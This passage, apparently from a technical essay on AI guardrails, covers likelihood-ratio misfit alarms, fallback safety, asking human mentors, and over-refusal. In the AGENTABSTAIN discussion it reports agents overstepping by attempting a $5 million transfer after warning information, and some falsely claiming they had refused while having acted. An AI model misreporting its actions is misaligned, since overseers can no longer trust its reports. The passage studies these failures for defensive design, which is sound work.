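A lower δ makes the alarm slower. If a fault causes warnings in 30% of hours from the start, the ratio typically reaches 100 after about 18 hours and 1,000 after about 26. The guarantee limits only false alarms, not harm before the alarm sounds. If the fault is a sticking valve and the agent raises the pressure in each of those 18 hours, the chance of avoiding harm over that time is about 2%. The alarm is much more useful when the warnings come before the agent proposes anything dangerous. If the vessel is corroded and warnings come at C's rate, the alarm will probably never sound.

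Once the alarm sounds, it should stay on until somebody resets it. Two quiet hours after the sixth warning would bring the ratio down to about 85, and a guardrail that checked only the current value would start allowing the action again. Keeping the alarm on doesn't raise the bound on the probability of a false alarm, because Ville's inequality already covers the highest value the ratio ever reaches.

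Faults that begin late are a bigger problem. Suppose the plant has run for 1,000 hours with warnings at exactly C's rate before the fault starts. The reference assumes one constant rate for the whole run, so the earlier hours slow its response, and the alarm takes about 130 hours instead of 18. The designer can start a fresh reference each day and divide δ among them, giving day 1 a half, day 2 a sixth, day 3 a twelfth and so on, so that the shares add up to δ. The reference that starts with the fault, on day 42, has to predict the data better by a factor of about 180,000, but it reaches that factor in about 43 hours because the old data no longer slow it.

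The same kind of budget helps with several sensors. A hypothesis that is vague about all ten sensors does badly when nine of them behave as expected. The designer can instead average the ratios of ten references, each vague about one sensor and in agreement with C about the rest. If one sensor gives six warnings and the others give one each, the average is about 16, too low for an alarm at δ = 0.01. A seventh warning from that sensor raises it to about 153. The alarm therefore needs one more warning than it would if the designer had known in advance which sensor would behave unexpectedly.

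The guarantee has three limits. First, the alarm will never sound if the set includes a hypothesis that lets the warning rate take whatever value fits best, because that hypothesis will always explain the readings at least as well as the reference. Second, if the true hypothesis is in the set but the network has not proposed it, the guardrail cannot compare it with the reference, and the bound on false alarms does not apply. Third, the bound applies only when a hypothesis is exactly true, so it does not limit how often alarms are wrong in use. If the real warning rate is 5.5% and C predicts 5%, the alarm will typically sound after four or five years, although C is close enough for any practical purpose.

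### Abandoning a belief after a surprise

In economics, *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) describes an agent who drops her beliefs in much the same way when she receives news that she thought too improbable. She assigns a probability to each of several candidate priors, each a complete view of the world, and acts on the most probable one. If that prior gave the news a probability above a threshold, she updates it by Bayes' rule. Otherwise she uses the news to update the probabilities of the candidates, and adopts whichever is now most probable.

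In an example with three candidates, A, B and C, C starts slightly ahead. After six warnings the agent abandons C, reconsiders all three and chooses C again, because it is still by far the most probable. Changing paradigm only helps if a better one is available, so a guardrail with nothing better than C needs to be able to refuse instead.

An earlier working paper by Ortoleva (2010) extends the model to a cautious agent who holds a set of priors and judges each option by the most pessimistic one. The agent keeps the set only if every prior in it gave the news a probability above the threshold. A guardrail using this rule would abandon its hypotheses too readily. With a threshold of 0.01, a single warning in 20 hours would make it abandon the whole set, because A gives that run a probability of 0.8%, even though B and C both pass. The likelihood-ratio rule keeps the set as long as one hypothesis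 passes.

Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, points out a more basic problem with thresholds on the probability of the news, which is that something improbable may be certain to happen. In the plant example, the most probable record under C is one with no warnings, and after 90 hours even that record has a probability below 0.01. An agent who applied a threshold of 0.01 to the whole record would therefore reject C within 90 hours whatever happened, even if C were true. Weinstein also notes that the model allows any threshold below 1, so the theory hardly limits what the agent may believe.

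He nevertheless defends occasional departures from Bayes' rule. Under the rule, someone who is sure that a coin is fair must still give heads a probability of one half after 100 heads in a row. They can fix this by allowing for every constant bias, but then a long run of alternating heads and tails only strengthens their belief that the coin is fair and its tosses are independent. Nobody can list every such pattern in advance, so a sensible person will sometimes want to throw out the model.

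The usual objection is that a person who might abandon Bayes' rule can be caught in a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. For example, the plant might sell next week's extra output today, expecting to raise the pressure, and then pay to cancel the sale when the alarm sounds. Weinstein proves that the guaranteed loss is at most the probability, by the person's initial beliefs, of ever abandoning Bayes' rule, multiplied by the most they can lose on bets made afterwards. If that probability is 5% and they never risk more than $100 on those later bets, the guaranteed loss is at most $5.

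The relevant probability for the guardrail is at most δ, because no hypothesis in the set assigns a false alarm a higher probability. If δ is 0.01 and at most 100 units are at stake after the alarm, the guaranteed loss is at most one unit. Weinstein's bound addresses only the charge of inconsistency. It does not count losses from refusing when C was right about harm or from choosing a bad fallback, and these can still be large.

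His last result helps when people invent new tests during a run. An operator who notices something odd may plan to reject the hypotheses if a particular pattern appears later, provided that the pattern is still improbable when the plan is made. The probabilities of the patterns in all these plans must add up to no more than the total allowance. In the plant, the probability of five or more warnings in the next 20 hours is about 0.0026 under C. With an allowance of 1%, the operator could make three plans to reject C on a pattern this improbable, but not a fourth. The daily references follow the same logic, with the allowance divided up in advance.

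*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) describes a test that an AI system can run on its hypothesis about another agent's behavior while they interact. At each step, the program draws an action that the other agent would take if the hypothesis were true. It scores the real and simulated action sequences on several measures of fit, then compares the difference between their scores with the differences between pairs of simulated sequences. If the difference between the real and simulated scores is too extreme, the program rejects the hypothesis. The distribution of these differences can be very lopsided early on, so the program fits a skewed bell curve instead of a symmetrical one.

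They suggest that after persistent rejection the program could build a new hypothesis or fall back on a default such as a maximin strategy, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of raising the pressure is a rupture and the worst outcome of holding it is a lost unit of production, a program using maximin refuses to raise it. If holding it could also end in a rupture, maximin doesn't favor either option. Planning for the worst case can also give poorer results. Albrecht and Stone recount that early chess programs planned against a perfect opponent, and that researchers got better results by exploiting the weaknesses of real players.

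Albrecht and Ramamoorthy treat their test as one piece of evidence among others, and they did not design it to bound false alarms over a whole run. One of their examples shows that a short record can establish little. The other agent has three possible actions, and the hypothesis gave the agent's five choices so far probabilities of 10%, 20%, 20%, 60% and 20%. A reference that gives every action a probability of one third makes those choices only about nine times as likely as the hypothesis does, so the likelihood-ratio rule would require more evidence at δ = 0.01. Their test also does not choose actions that would expose a wrong hypothesis, and they found that this passivity can be a drawback.

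### Whether the fallback is safe

In the plant, the six warnings came at normal pressure, so a guardrail that responds by holding the pressure steady keeps the plant in the condition that nobody can explain. Shutting down may be better, but not if the vessel is likely to crack as it cools. Whether a fallback is safe depends on how the plant works, and the alarm has shown that the guardrail's hypotheses about that are wrong.

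The 2026 paper on Scientist AI, a design for a predictor with no goals of its own, builds the fallback into the measure of risk. Bengio and colleagues define the risk of releasing an answer as

increase in risk = ln(odds of harm if the system releases the answer) − ln(odds of harm if it withholds the answer)

and count a negative result as zero. If the increase reaches a threshold, the system gives no answer, which can trigger a fallback. This holds the system responsible only for the harm it adds. They assume that withholding is the conservative choice and leads to inaction. Where withholding is itself risky, they write, the threshold "requires separate analysis", and a system that takes actions needs a conservative default.

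A guardrail that compares log-odds can allow a dangerous action when the fallback is also dangerous. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 if the plant raises the pressure and 0.0005 if it doesn't. The difference in log-odds is 0.69. Now suppose the valve is sticking, and the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.15. The difference is only 0.35. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would refuse to raise the pressure in the first case, where doing so adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk, and allow it in the second, where it adds 5 percentage points.

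Both probabilities also come from the same predictor. If its hypotheses fit badly, its estimates for releasing and withholding are equally doubtful, and the comparison includes no measure of misfit that would reveal this. The threshold also applies to one decision at a time, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could add up to an unacceptable risk. If a hundred releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects added up, the odds would be about 148 times as high. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, and someone has to check or assume that it is met.

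Engineers of physical systems have dealt with this by designing the fallback first. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system while a simple, well-understood one stands by. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region where that controller can still keep it safe. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, starts from a mathematical system model already proved safe and derives a monitor that checks whether the real system's behaviour fits the model. A violation triggers a fail-safe action.

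ModelPlex is the closer parallel because a mismatch between model and observations triggers it. But its monitors check each step against definite limits, whereas the likelihood-ratio alarm has to collect hours of random warnings. That delay matters because, as Simplex shows, a fallback is useful only while the system can still reach safety from its current state. Calculating which states allow this also relies on a model, and if the mismatch affects that model, the simple controller may fail too.

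The case for a fallback should therefore rest on something other than A, B and C, such as the plant's record of shutdowns. To be 95% confident that a shutdown causes harm less than 1% of the time, an operator needs about 300 shutdowns in a row without harm. Even then, most of those shutdowns will have happened under ordinary conditions rather than during an unexplained fault.

Stopping halfway through a task can be worse than finishing it or never starting. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that a user asks to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some cancelled the flight first and then found no suitable seat, which left the user with no flight. Refusing to continue at that point could no longer prevent the harm. A guardrail has to check the whole sequence before the first irreversible step, or make sure the agent can stop safely between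 any two steps.

### Noticing a problem without refusing

A misfit signal prevents harm only if a refusal follows. Liu and colleagues tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should act. The other differs only in one detail that makes it wrong to act, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or two contradictory records. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero.

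The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. Newer models have since overtaken the leaders in the test, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern of errors is informative. The models did worst on contradictory evidence, the category closest to misfit, with an average of 28%. In one such task, a file's metadata gave its version as 2024, but the official registry gave it as 2025. The models were no more likely to hold back when an action would change something than when the user only wanted a report.

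In tasks where the problem came to light during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the information that should have stopped the agent. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have abstained, they claimed to have refused but had carried out the critical action or delivered the requested report. An operator who relied on these claims would think the fallback had worked.

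An agent doesn't necessarily notice the information a tool returns. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two fairly small open models questions that lacked a necessary fact, and used another language model to judge whether the models' written reasoning mentioned the gap. Both models noticed the gap about half the time, and when they did, they still gave a definite answer in about 60% of cases.

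The team compared three remedies. The first was a prompt telling the model to check for missing information first. The second, plain reinforcement learning on questions with and without missing facts, led to no more abstention overall than the prompt. The third, judge-first training, was the most effective. It trained the model to declare each question answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it, and to stop at once if it was unanswerable.

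| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained after noticing | Answered sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 45.3% | 41.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek, prompt | 56.5% | 93.3% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek, judge-first training | 88.7% | 99.8% | 92.4% |
| Qwen, unchanged | 52.9% | 40.0% | 100% |
| Qwen, prompt | 72.8% | 90.4% | 98.8% |
| Qwen, judge-first training | 72.9% | 99.3% | 94.7% |

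The prompt accounted for most of the improvement in getting models to refuse when they noticed a missing fact, and it barely reduced how often they answered sound questions. Judge-first training nearly eliminated the remaining cases in which models noticed a missing fact but didn't refuse, but the models then declined 5% to 8% of questions that they could have answered. For Qwen, training barely improved detection beyond what the prompt achieved, and the trained model still overlooked more than a quarter of the missing facts. A missing fact in a question is also easier to define than a missing hypothesis about the world, so these figures may overstate how well the same training would work for misfit.

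All this favours putting the refusal in ordinary code outside the model, so that misfit above the threshold blocks the action whatever the model concludes. But code that combines several signals can fail too. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for recognising AI-generated images. Three detectors produce five scores, and a small learned program combines them into one probability. If a detector fails on an image, the program receives a missing value in place of its score.

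No detector failed on 2,080 ordinary images. The team then constructed 14 unusual files. For one of them, an image of a single pixel, four of the five detectors returned no score and the fifth gave only a 2% probability that AI had made the image, but the combined system gave 99.85%. For an image 4,096 pixels long and three wide, only two detectors returned scores. Both favored a real photograph, but the system gave 99.91% for AI. When all five scores were missing, the learned program returned 99.95%, because it had not been trained on missing scores and its untested default favored AI. The system warned that some detectors had failed but still reported the probability.

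Two simple rules outside the learned program corrected both errors. One withholds the verdict unless at least two detectors of different design have returned scores. The other averages the remaining scores. Counting designs instead of scores matters because three of the five scores came from copies of one detector, which failed together because they shared a processing step. The evidence is limited because the team tested the rules on only these two files, and the failures were technical faults rather than signs that the image was unfamiliar to the detectors.

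In an earlier version of the image system, a detector that failed recorded a zero, which meant "certainly real". The same mistake is easy to make in the plant. If the plant's sensor fails and the software records each missing reading as a quiet hour, the likelihood ratio falls and the fit appears to improve, even though the guardrail has stopped receiving data. The guardrail should record those hours as missing and refuse when too few readings have arrived, whatever the ratio is.

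## Asking a human when no hypothesis fits

If the guardrail refuses the action, the pressure stays where it is, but nobody learns what caused the warnings, and the agent may propose the same action an hour later. The guardrail can also send the question to a human, such as the plant's engineer. How much this helps depends on the engineer's answer.

### A verdict, an observation or a hypothesis

The simplest reply is a verdict that allows or forbids this rise in pressure. It settles the current decision, but A, B and C predict the same warning rates as before, and C still explains the 20 hours badly. An hour later the guardrail faces the same misfit and has to ask again. Adding the verdicts to its data wouldn't help much, because they are mainly evidence about what engineers approve.

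The engineer could instead supply new hypotheses. Suppose she suggests two possible causes of a 30% warning rate, the sticking valve and a loose connector. Either would remove the misfit. The probability of harm is 0.2 with the sticking valve and 0.001 with the loose connector, the same as under C. If she thinks the two causes are equally likely, the average probability of harm is about 0.1 and the harm bound is 0.2, so the guardrail still refuses. It should test both causes on later readings, as it would test hypotheses from a network.

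The guardrail needs a new observation to choose between the two causes. The engineer tightens the connector, and the guardrail watches for another 20 hours. If the connector was the cause, warnings should fall to C's 5%, and the chance of seeing two or fewer is 92%, compared with 3.5% if the valve is sticking. Two or fewer warnings would favour the connector by about 26 to 1, which brings the average harm down to about 0.008, just under the limit. A guardrail that takes the highest figure in a credible set with α at 0.01 would need odds of about 100 to 1, so it would have to watch for longer.

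Sometimes a new observation resolves the misfit without a new hypothesis. If an inspection shows that the connector produced all six warnings, the guardrail can discard them, and C no longer has to explain them. But if the engineer finds the valve sticking, she also has to supply the valve hypothesis, because A, B and C don't account for a sticking valve.

### A mentor for a pessimistic agent

Most of the theory about asking for help concerns a human who gives the right answer or shows what to do. The simplest version is "knows what it knows" learning, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2008. The learner must never make a wrong prediction, but it may abstain and then receive the answer. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) states that if a finite set of *n* hypotheses contains the truth, the learner can avoid all mistakes while abstaining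 at most *n* − 1 times. It predicts only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, so each answer it receives eliminates at least one. But if the set doesn't contain the truth, all the hypotheses can agree on a wrong prediction, and the learner makes it without asking. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) drops the assumption that the truth is in the set, but its guarantees concern regret, which is how far a learner falls short of some benchmark, so they don't rule out mistakes.

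Cohen and Hutter (2020) study a much more general case in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent collects rewards between 0 and 1 in a world where the next event can depend on the whole history and some mistakes are permanent. It has a list of possible models of the world and another of possible models of its mentor, a human or trusted program that can choose an action for it.

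At each step, the agent takes the most probable world models until together they hold more than a fixed share β of the posterior, such as 95%. It then finds the plan with the highest worst-case reward under those models, and that reward is the pessimistic value. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it randomly draws one world model and one mentor model, weighted by their posteriors, and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. If this reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the pessimistic value is zero, because every plan then earns nothing under at least one of those models.

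Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They give no upper bound on the total number of questions. If the probability fell in proportion to one over the number of steps, for example, the expected total would still grow without bound.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. If an event is simple enough to compute from the history, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it unless the mentor has already done so. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, or even recognise it.

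For each such event, the proof uses a world model that matches the true world until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until then the two models predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at its initial value, c. If β is high enough for the agent to consult this model, any plan that causes the event at once has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses another plan or asks. The chance that this protection ever fails is at most

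(1 − β) ÷ (c × the prior of the true world)

With a prior of one third, a c of 0.001 and a tolerated failure rate of 5%, β has to be about 99.998%. A period in which the mentor makes every decision can lower the required β, because it raises the posterior of the true world before the agent takes over.

These results require the agent's lists to include the true world and the mentor's true policy. Cohen and Hutter, like Bengio, would meet the first condition with a list of all computable world models, which is impractical for the same reason. Similarly, the imitation program of Cohen and colleagues resembles its demonstrator only if the true model of the demonstrator is among the top models.

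With only A, B and C on the list, the comparison with the mentor would not reveal the problem in the plant. It depends on the rewards that the models predict, not on how well they fit, so six warnings would give the agent no reason to ask. Models that predict zero reward would help, because a copy of C that predicts ruin after the first rise in pressure keeps a fixed fraction of C's posterior, however badly C fits. A pessimistic enough agent would therefore leave the first rise to the mentor, even though the true model is missing. Once the mentor has raised the pressure without harm, that copy is refuted, and protection depends on copies that predict ruin after narrower events, such as raising the pressure after six warnings in 20 hours. These would usually have a smaller c, so the agent needs a higher β to consult them.

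Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor of this kind to show their guardrail which actions are harmless, which would limit its caution. However, Cohen and Hutter's mentor chooses the action, whereas a guardrail's reviewer usually judges an action someone else proposed. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person watching for danger may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to failure, even if that person would never have carried it out. This is a reason to ask the engineer what pressure she would set instead of asking her to approve the agent's choice.

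### Asking in unfamiliar situations

An agent can also decide when to ask without any hypotheses about the world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces T situations in turn, each described by n numbers. In each situation, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never sees these probabilities. Regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The aim is for regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks in an ever smaller share of situations.

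They first show that, in general, an agent cannot both ask rarely and avoid catastrophe. Suppose the possible situations fall into many small sections, and the agent can't infer the right action in one section from the right action in another. If it rarely asks the mentor, it has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over a long run the agent becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

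The aim is achievable under two assumptions. One is that the mentor's action in a situation is nearly as safe in similar situations, losing at most a constant times the distance between them in safety. The other is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent gives more weight to policies in the class that have matched the mentor, and sometimes asks the mentor at random to keep the weights accurate. It also asks before taking an action if every recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action is too far from the current one. Learning the policy limits the number of mistakes, while the distance test limits how dangerous each one can be. Apart from constants and logarithms, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

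Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, and whose actions can permanently change what they face next. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. An agent that wrecks the plant and then makes the best of the wreckage therefore counts as a failure. The shortfall in reward and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table shows what the two growth rates imply for a run of a million situations, again leaving out constants and logarithms:

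| Numbers describing each situation | Share with a question, 2024 result | Share with a question, 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

The agent has to ask for help throughout the space of possible situations, and that space grows rapidly with each extra number needed to describe a situation. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n, the count of those numbers, is large. They suggest that a set of earlier examples could let the agent ask many fewer questions.

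Neither result requires a correct hypothesis about the world. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues criticise Bayesian methods for needing a prior that contains the true world model or an approximation to it. But their own agent needs a class of policies that contains the mentor's, so it still needs a correct hypothesis about the mentor. This requirement is probably easier to meet, though not trivial when the mentor is a human expert. The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which the 2025 paper compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists.

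In the plant, this agent would ask the engineer after six warnings if the description of each situation included the number of recent warnings and she had only ever advised on quieter periods. If the description left out the warnings, the situation would look familiar. A situation can also be familiar when no hypothesis fits it. Once the engineer has advised on a few periods with six warnings, the agent treats such periods as familiar and follows her advice, even if nobody has found the cause. Because regret measures the agent against the mentor, an agent that copies an equally puzzled engineer satisfies the theorem.

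### An expert who removes a misleading statistic

*Approximate Bayesian Computation with Domain Expert in the Loop* (Bharti, Filstroff and Kaski, 2022) reports an experiment with a real expert. Approximate Bayesian computation fits a simulator to data when nobody can calculate the likelihood. It runs the simulator with many parameter values and keeps the values whose output resembles the data on a few summary statistics, such as averages and variances.

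The team used a simulator of radio signals with three unknown parameters and six statistics. They added noise to the data so that no parameter values could reproduce one of the statistics. A standard automatic method then estimated two of the parameters at the edge of the permitted range, far from their true values. A radio propagation expert saw the estimates before and after the program added each statistic, noticed that the faulty one made them worse, and excluded it. With the expert's help, the estimates remained fairly stable as the noise increased.

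The expert also excluded the faulty statistic in a test with much less noise, though there was still enough to make the automatic method fail. But Bharti and colleagues warn that milder misspecification may be difficult to spot from the estimates. The study involved one expert and one artificial fault, so we can't tell from it how often experts would succeed.

The program does much worse when the expert makes mistakes. In a simpler test with simulated answers, it had to find the two useful statistics among five. It chose exactly those two in all 100 runs when the answers were always right, in 72 when they were right 90% of the time, and in 27 when they were right 75% of the time.

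A guardrail should be careful about copying this remedy. In the plant, it would mean ignoring the warning sensor. C would then fit the remaining data, and the harm bound would stay at 0.001. That is correct if the connector is loose but dangerous if the valve is sticking. The radio team knew that their added noise had caused the mismatch, but the engineer doesn't know what caused the warnings. She should therefore discard readings only when she has separate evidence that they are wrong, such as finding that the connector is faulty.

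### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the none-of-these hypothesis has a posterior of 32% after six warnings and a harm probability of 0.1. Asking takes 0.2 units of the engineer's time. For now, assume that she answers at once, can always tell whether A, B and C are all wrong, and forbids the action if they are.

| Choice | Average loss in units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the pressure | 100 × (0.32 × 0.1 + 0.68 × 0.001) | 3.3 |
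| Refuse | 1 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.2 + 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 0.1 | 0.6 |

In the last row, she forbids the action in 32% of cases, which loses a unit of production. In the other 68% she allows it, which leaves C's small risk of harm.

If p is the posterior probability of the none-of-these hypothesis, the expected loss is 0.1 + 9.9p for acting and 0.3 + 0.9p for asking. Asking is the best choice when p is between about 2% and 78%. With a prior of 0.001, the guardrail should allow the action after four warnings in 20 hours, because p is only 1%. It should ask after five or six warnings, and refuse without asking after seven, when p reaches 82%.

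That last result holds only if the answer is useful for a single hour. If the engineer's answer stays valid, then even at 82% there is an 18% chance that she clears C and saves 0.9 units in every later hour. The expected saving is about 0.16 units an hour, which would make up for the burden of asking in less than two hours. In that case, the guardrail should refuse for now and also ask her.

These numbers depend on the 32%, so they share its weakness. The narrower none-of-these hypothesis gave 1.5%, and at that figure asking would lose only about 0.07 units more than acting without asking, whereas at 32% acting would lose 2.7 units more than asking. Asking is therefore sensible whenever the misfit signal passes its threshold, even if the calculation comes out slightly in favour of acting.

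The reviewer's reliability matters more. If she approves a fraction r of cases without looking, asking loses about 0.59 + 2.88r, which exceeds the loss from refusing once r is above about 14%. The same limit applies to the fraction of cases with wrong hypotheses that a careful reviewer overlooks, because an approval does extra damage only in those cases. If the harm probability in those cases is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the limit falls to about 7%. An engineer who has already seen dozens of false alarms could easily exceed either limit.

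A reviewer who always forbids the action is also useless, but asking her leads to a smaller loss. That loss is 1.2 units, the penalty for refusing plus the penalty for asking.

### What the request should contain

A request that contains only the proposed action and C's harm figure of 0.001 may lead the human to approve the action, since 0.001 is well below the limit. It also omits the reason for asking: the observations contradict the hypothesis behind that figure. In the radio study, Bharti and colleagues showed the expert a statistic's effect on the estimates as well as its name, because they thought the name alone might not be enough for the expert to recognise a problem.

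The request should therefore start with the six warnings that failed the check and the check's result, 0.0003. The engineer also needs to know when each warning occurred and what the plant was doing at the time, because six warnings in a row might suggest a different fault from six that each came after a valve opened.

The guardrail next lists the hypotheses it has tried, with their warning rates and harm figures, and the result of any search for others. This keeps the engineer from proposing a hypothesis that has already failed, and may help her notice what is missing, for example that none of the three mentions the relief valve. The mineral-exploration program made the same kind of request when it prompted geologists for better hypotheses.

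She also has to know what the action risks, so that she can judge how much effort to put into the question. That includes the worst plausible outcome, whether anyone can reverse the action, what would be lost with each hour of refusal, and what the fallback is. The request can include the figures 0.001 and 0.1, but it should label the first as C's estimate and the second as the designer's assumption about unknown faults.

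Buttons for approval and refusal can only collect a verdict. A better reply form asks the engineer for a suspected cause and an observation that would test it, such as the number of warnings after tightening the connector. It also lets her answer that she doesn't know, which the guardrail treats as a refusal. No experiment on guardrails supports this design, but having to name a cause makes it harder for a reviewer to approve without looking.

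People who are shown more may react to noise. Bharti and colleagues caution that this can happen when people see the estimates before and after each statistic, especially when the program has run few simulations. An engineer in the plant might similarly find an explanation for two warnings that came by chance, so the request should include how often a true hypothesis would produce a record at least as strange.

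### When no answer comes in time

The guardrail should treat no answer as a refusal. If it acted whenever nobody answered, an unanswered request would have the same effect as an approval given without looking, and asking would be worse than refusing once more than 14% of requests went unanswered. If it refuses, an unanswered request loses 1.2 units, and asking remains worthwhile until about 67% go unanswered. If holding the pressure is itself dangerous, the request needs a deadline, after which the guardrail moves to a safer fallback, such as a shutdown the operators have tested.

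In the simulation by Bengio and colleagues, there was nobody to ask, and the run ended when the guardrail rejected every action. A plant can't always shut down at that point, and it may have to operate for days before an expert arrives.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) examines what an agent can learn while it waits for human help. Liaw and Plaut point out that having a human supervise every AI system may be impractical, and that an agent may have to stay safe by itself until help comes. Their agent either follows an existing policy or abstains. If it abstains, its reward is always zero and it doesn't learn what reward the policy would have given. If it follows the policy, its reward is at most 1 but can be negative without limit.

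One approach assumes that the policy does well in one familiar situation and that its reward changes at a limited rate with distance from that situation. The agent follows the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops following it wherever the results already show that it does harm. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed source, the agent's average regret falls to zero. If every situation is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee this, because the first attempt might be disastrous and abstaining never shows whether it would have been.

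A guardrail with no engineer to ask could use the same idea by allowing very small rises in pressure and watching what happens. That would be reasonable only if harm increases gradually with pressure, and it doesn't for a vessel that bursts at a definite pressure. The method also has to start from familiar conditions, and the plant may already be outside them, because the six warnings came at normal pressure.

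## When the rule refuses too often

A misfit rule can also fail by blocking safe actions. It may react to errors too small to matter, or most of its alarms may be false because real misfit is rare. Refusing can keep the guardrail from getting the evidence it needs to stop refusing, and a problem in one part of the plant can stop work in another.

### Errors too small to matter

Suppose the true warning rate is 5.1% and C predicts 5%. Nobody running the plant would care about the difference, but any test will detect it with enough data. The gap stays at about 0.1 percentage points, while the standard error, the typical size of chance variation in the observed rate, keeps shrinking. After *n* readings it is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ *n*), which is 4.9 points for 20 readings and 0.031 points for half a million. At half a million, the gap is 3.2 standard errors, and C gives a probability of about 0.0006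 to a rate at least that far above its prediction. Collecting that many readings would take 57 years at one per hour, but less than a year at one per minute. The likelihood-ratio alarm takes longer, typically sounding after about 1.2 million readings at δ = 0.01.

According to *On approximate validation of models* (2019), Berkson noticed this rigidity of fit tests in 1938. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (2010) gives an example in which a bell curve describes 1,239 observations very well, but a standard test rejects it with a p-value of 0.0016. The paper proposes measuring how good a model is by the sample size at which it starts to fail. With a cut-off of 0.0003, C starts to fail at about 560,000 readings if the true rate is 5.1%, but at only about 20 if it is 30%. An operator learns much more from these numbers than from knowing only that a test rejected C.

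The remedy is to test for errors large enough to matter. *The Adequate Bootstrap* (2016) credits Hodges and Lehmann with first suggesting, in 1954, a test of whether data come from a distribution close to the model. *On approximate validation of models* develops a version in which a model passes if it could have produced all but a small share of the data. If that share is 1%, C passes at any warning rate from 4.95% to 5.95%, so a true rate of 5.1% is no reason to reject C, however many readings arrive.

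For a guardrail, the width of the range should depend on harm. When the designer widens the harm bound with a ball around C's prediction, the bound reaches the harm limit at a radius of 0.014 nats, roughly the distance from C's 5% warning rate to a rate of 2% or 9%. The designer could therefore treat any rate from 2% to 9% as close enough, and compare the vague reference with the rate in that range that best fits the readings. If the true rate is in the range, the best-fitting rate fits the readings at least as well as the true one, so the chance of a false alarm is still at most δ.

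The tolerance makes the alarm slower. At δ = 0.01, triggering it now takes eight warnings in 20 hours instead of six, and a fault that causes warnings in 30% of hours typically triggers it after about 35 hours instead of 18. The range also depends on the ball's assumption that C is about as wrong about harm as it is about warnings. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) describes Mayo's view that a test should check for violations that would make the model inadequate for the problem at hand. The sensor can't check for these directly because it doesn't measure harm.

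Tolerating error only while the simple model gives the better estimates would not be enough, because that tolerance shrinks as data accumulate and a guardrail needs a fixed one. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) shows that in large samples, deciding whether the simple model is better reduces to estimating a number *a* from one observation with a standard deviation of 1. Keeping the simple model amounts to guessing zero, which has a squared error of *a*². Using the observation has an average squared error of 1, so the simple model does better while *a* is between −1 and 1. With a true rate of 5.1%, C's error reaches one standard error after about 48,000 readings, and from then on the observed rate is the better estimate. This comparison is still useful for forecasting warnings.

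### Rare misfit and frequent alarms

Suppose serious misfit is present in 1 of every 10,000 checks, and the alarm detects it 90% of the time but also sounds in 1% of the other checks. In a million checks there are 100 real cases, of which the alarm catches 90, and 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. A plant that checks every hour would average about 88 false alarms a year and less than one real alarm.

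Computer security has faced this problem for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that detecting intruders requires a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his medical example, in which a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test has a 1% false-positive rate. Even if the test catches every case, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The detector of malicious commands described in that paper produced far more false positives than its developers had expected. They left human analysts to sort through them, because tightening the detector further might have made it miss real attacks.

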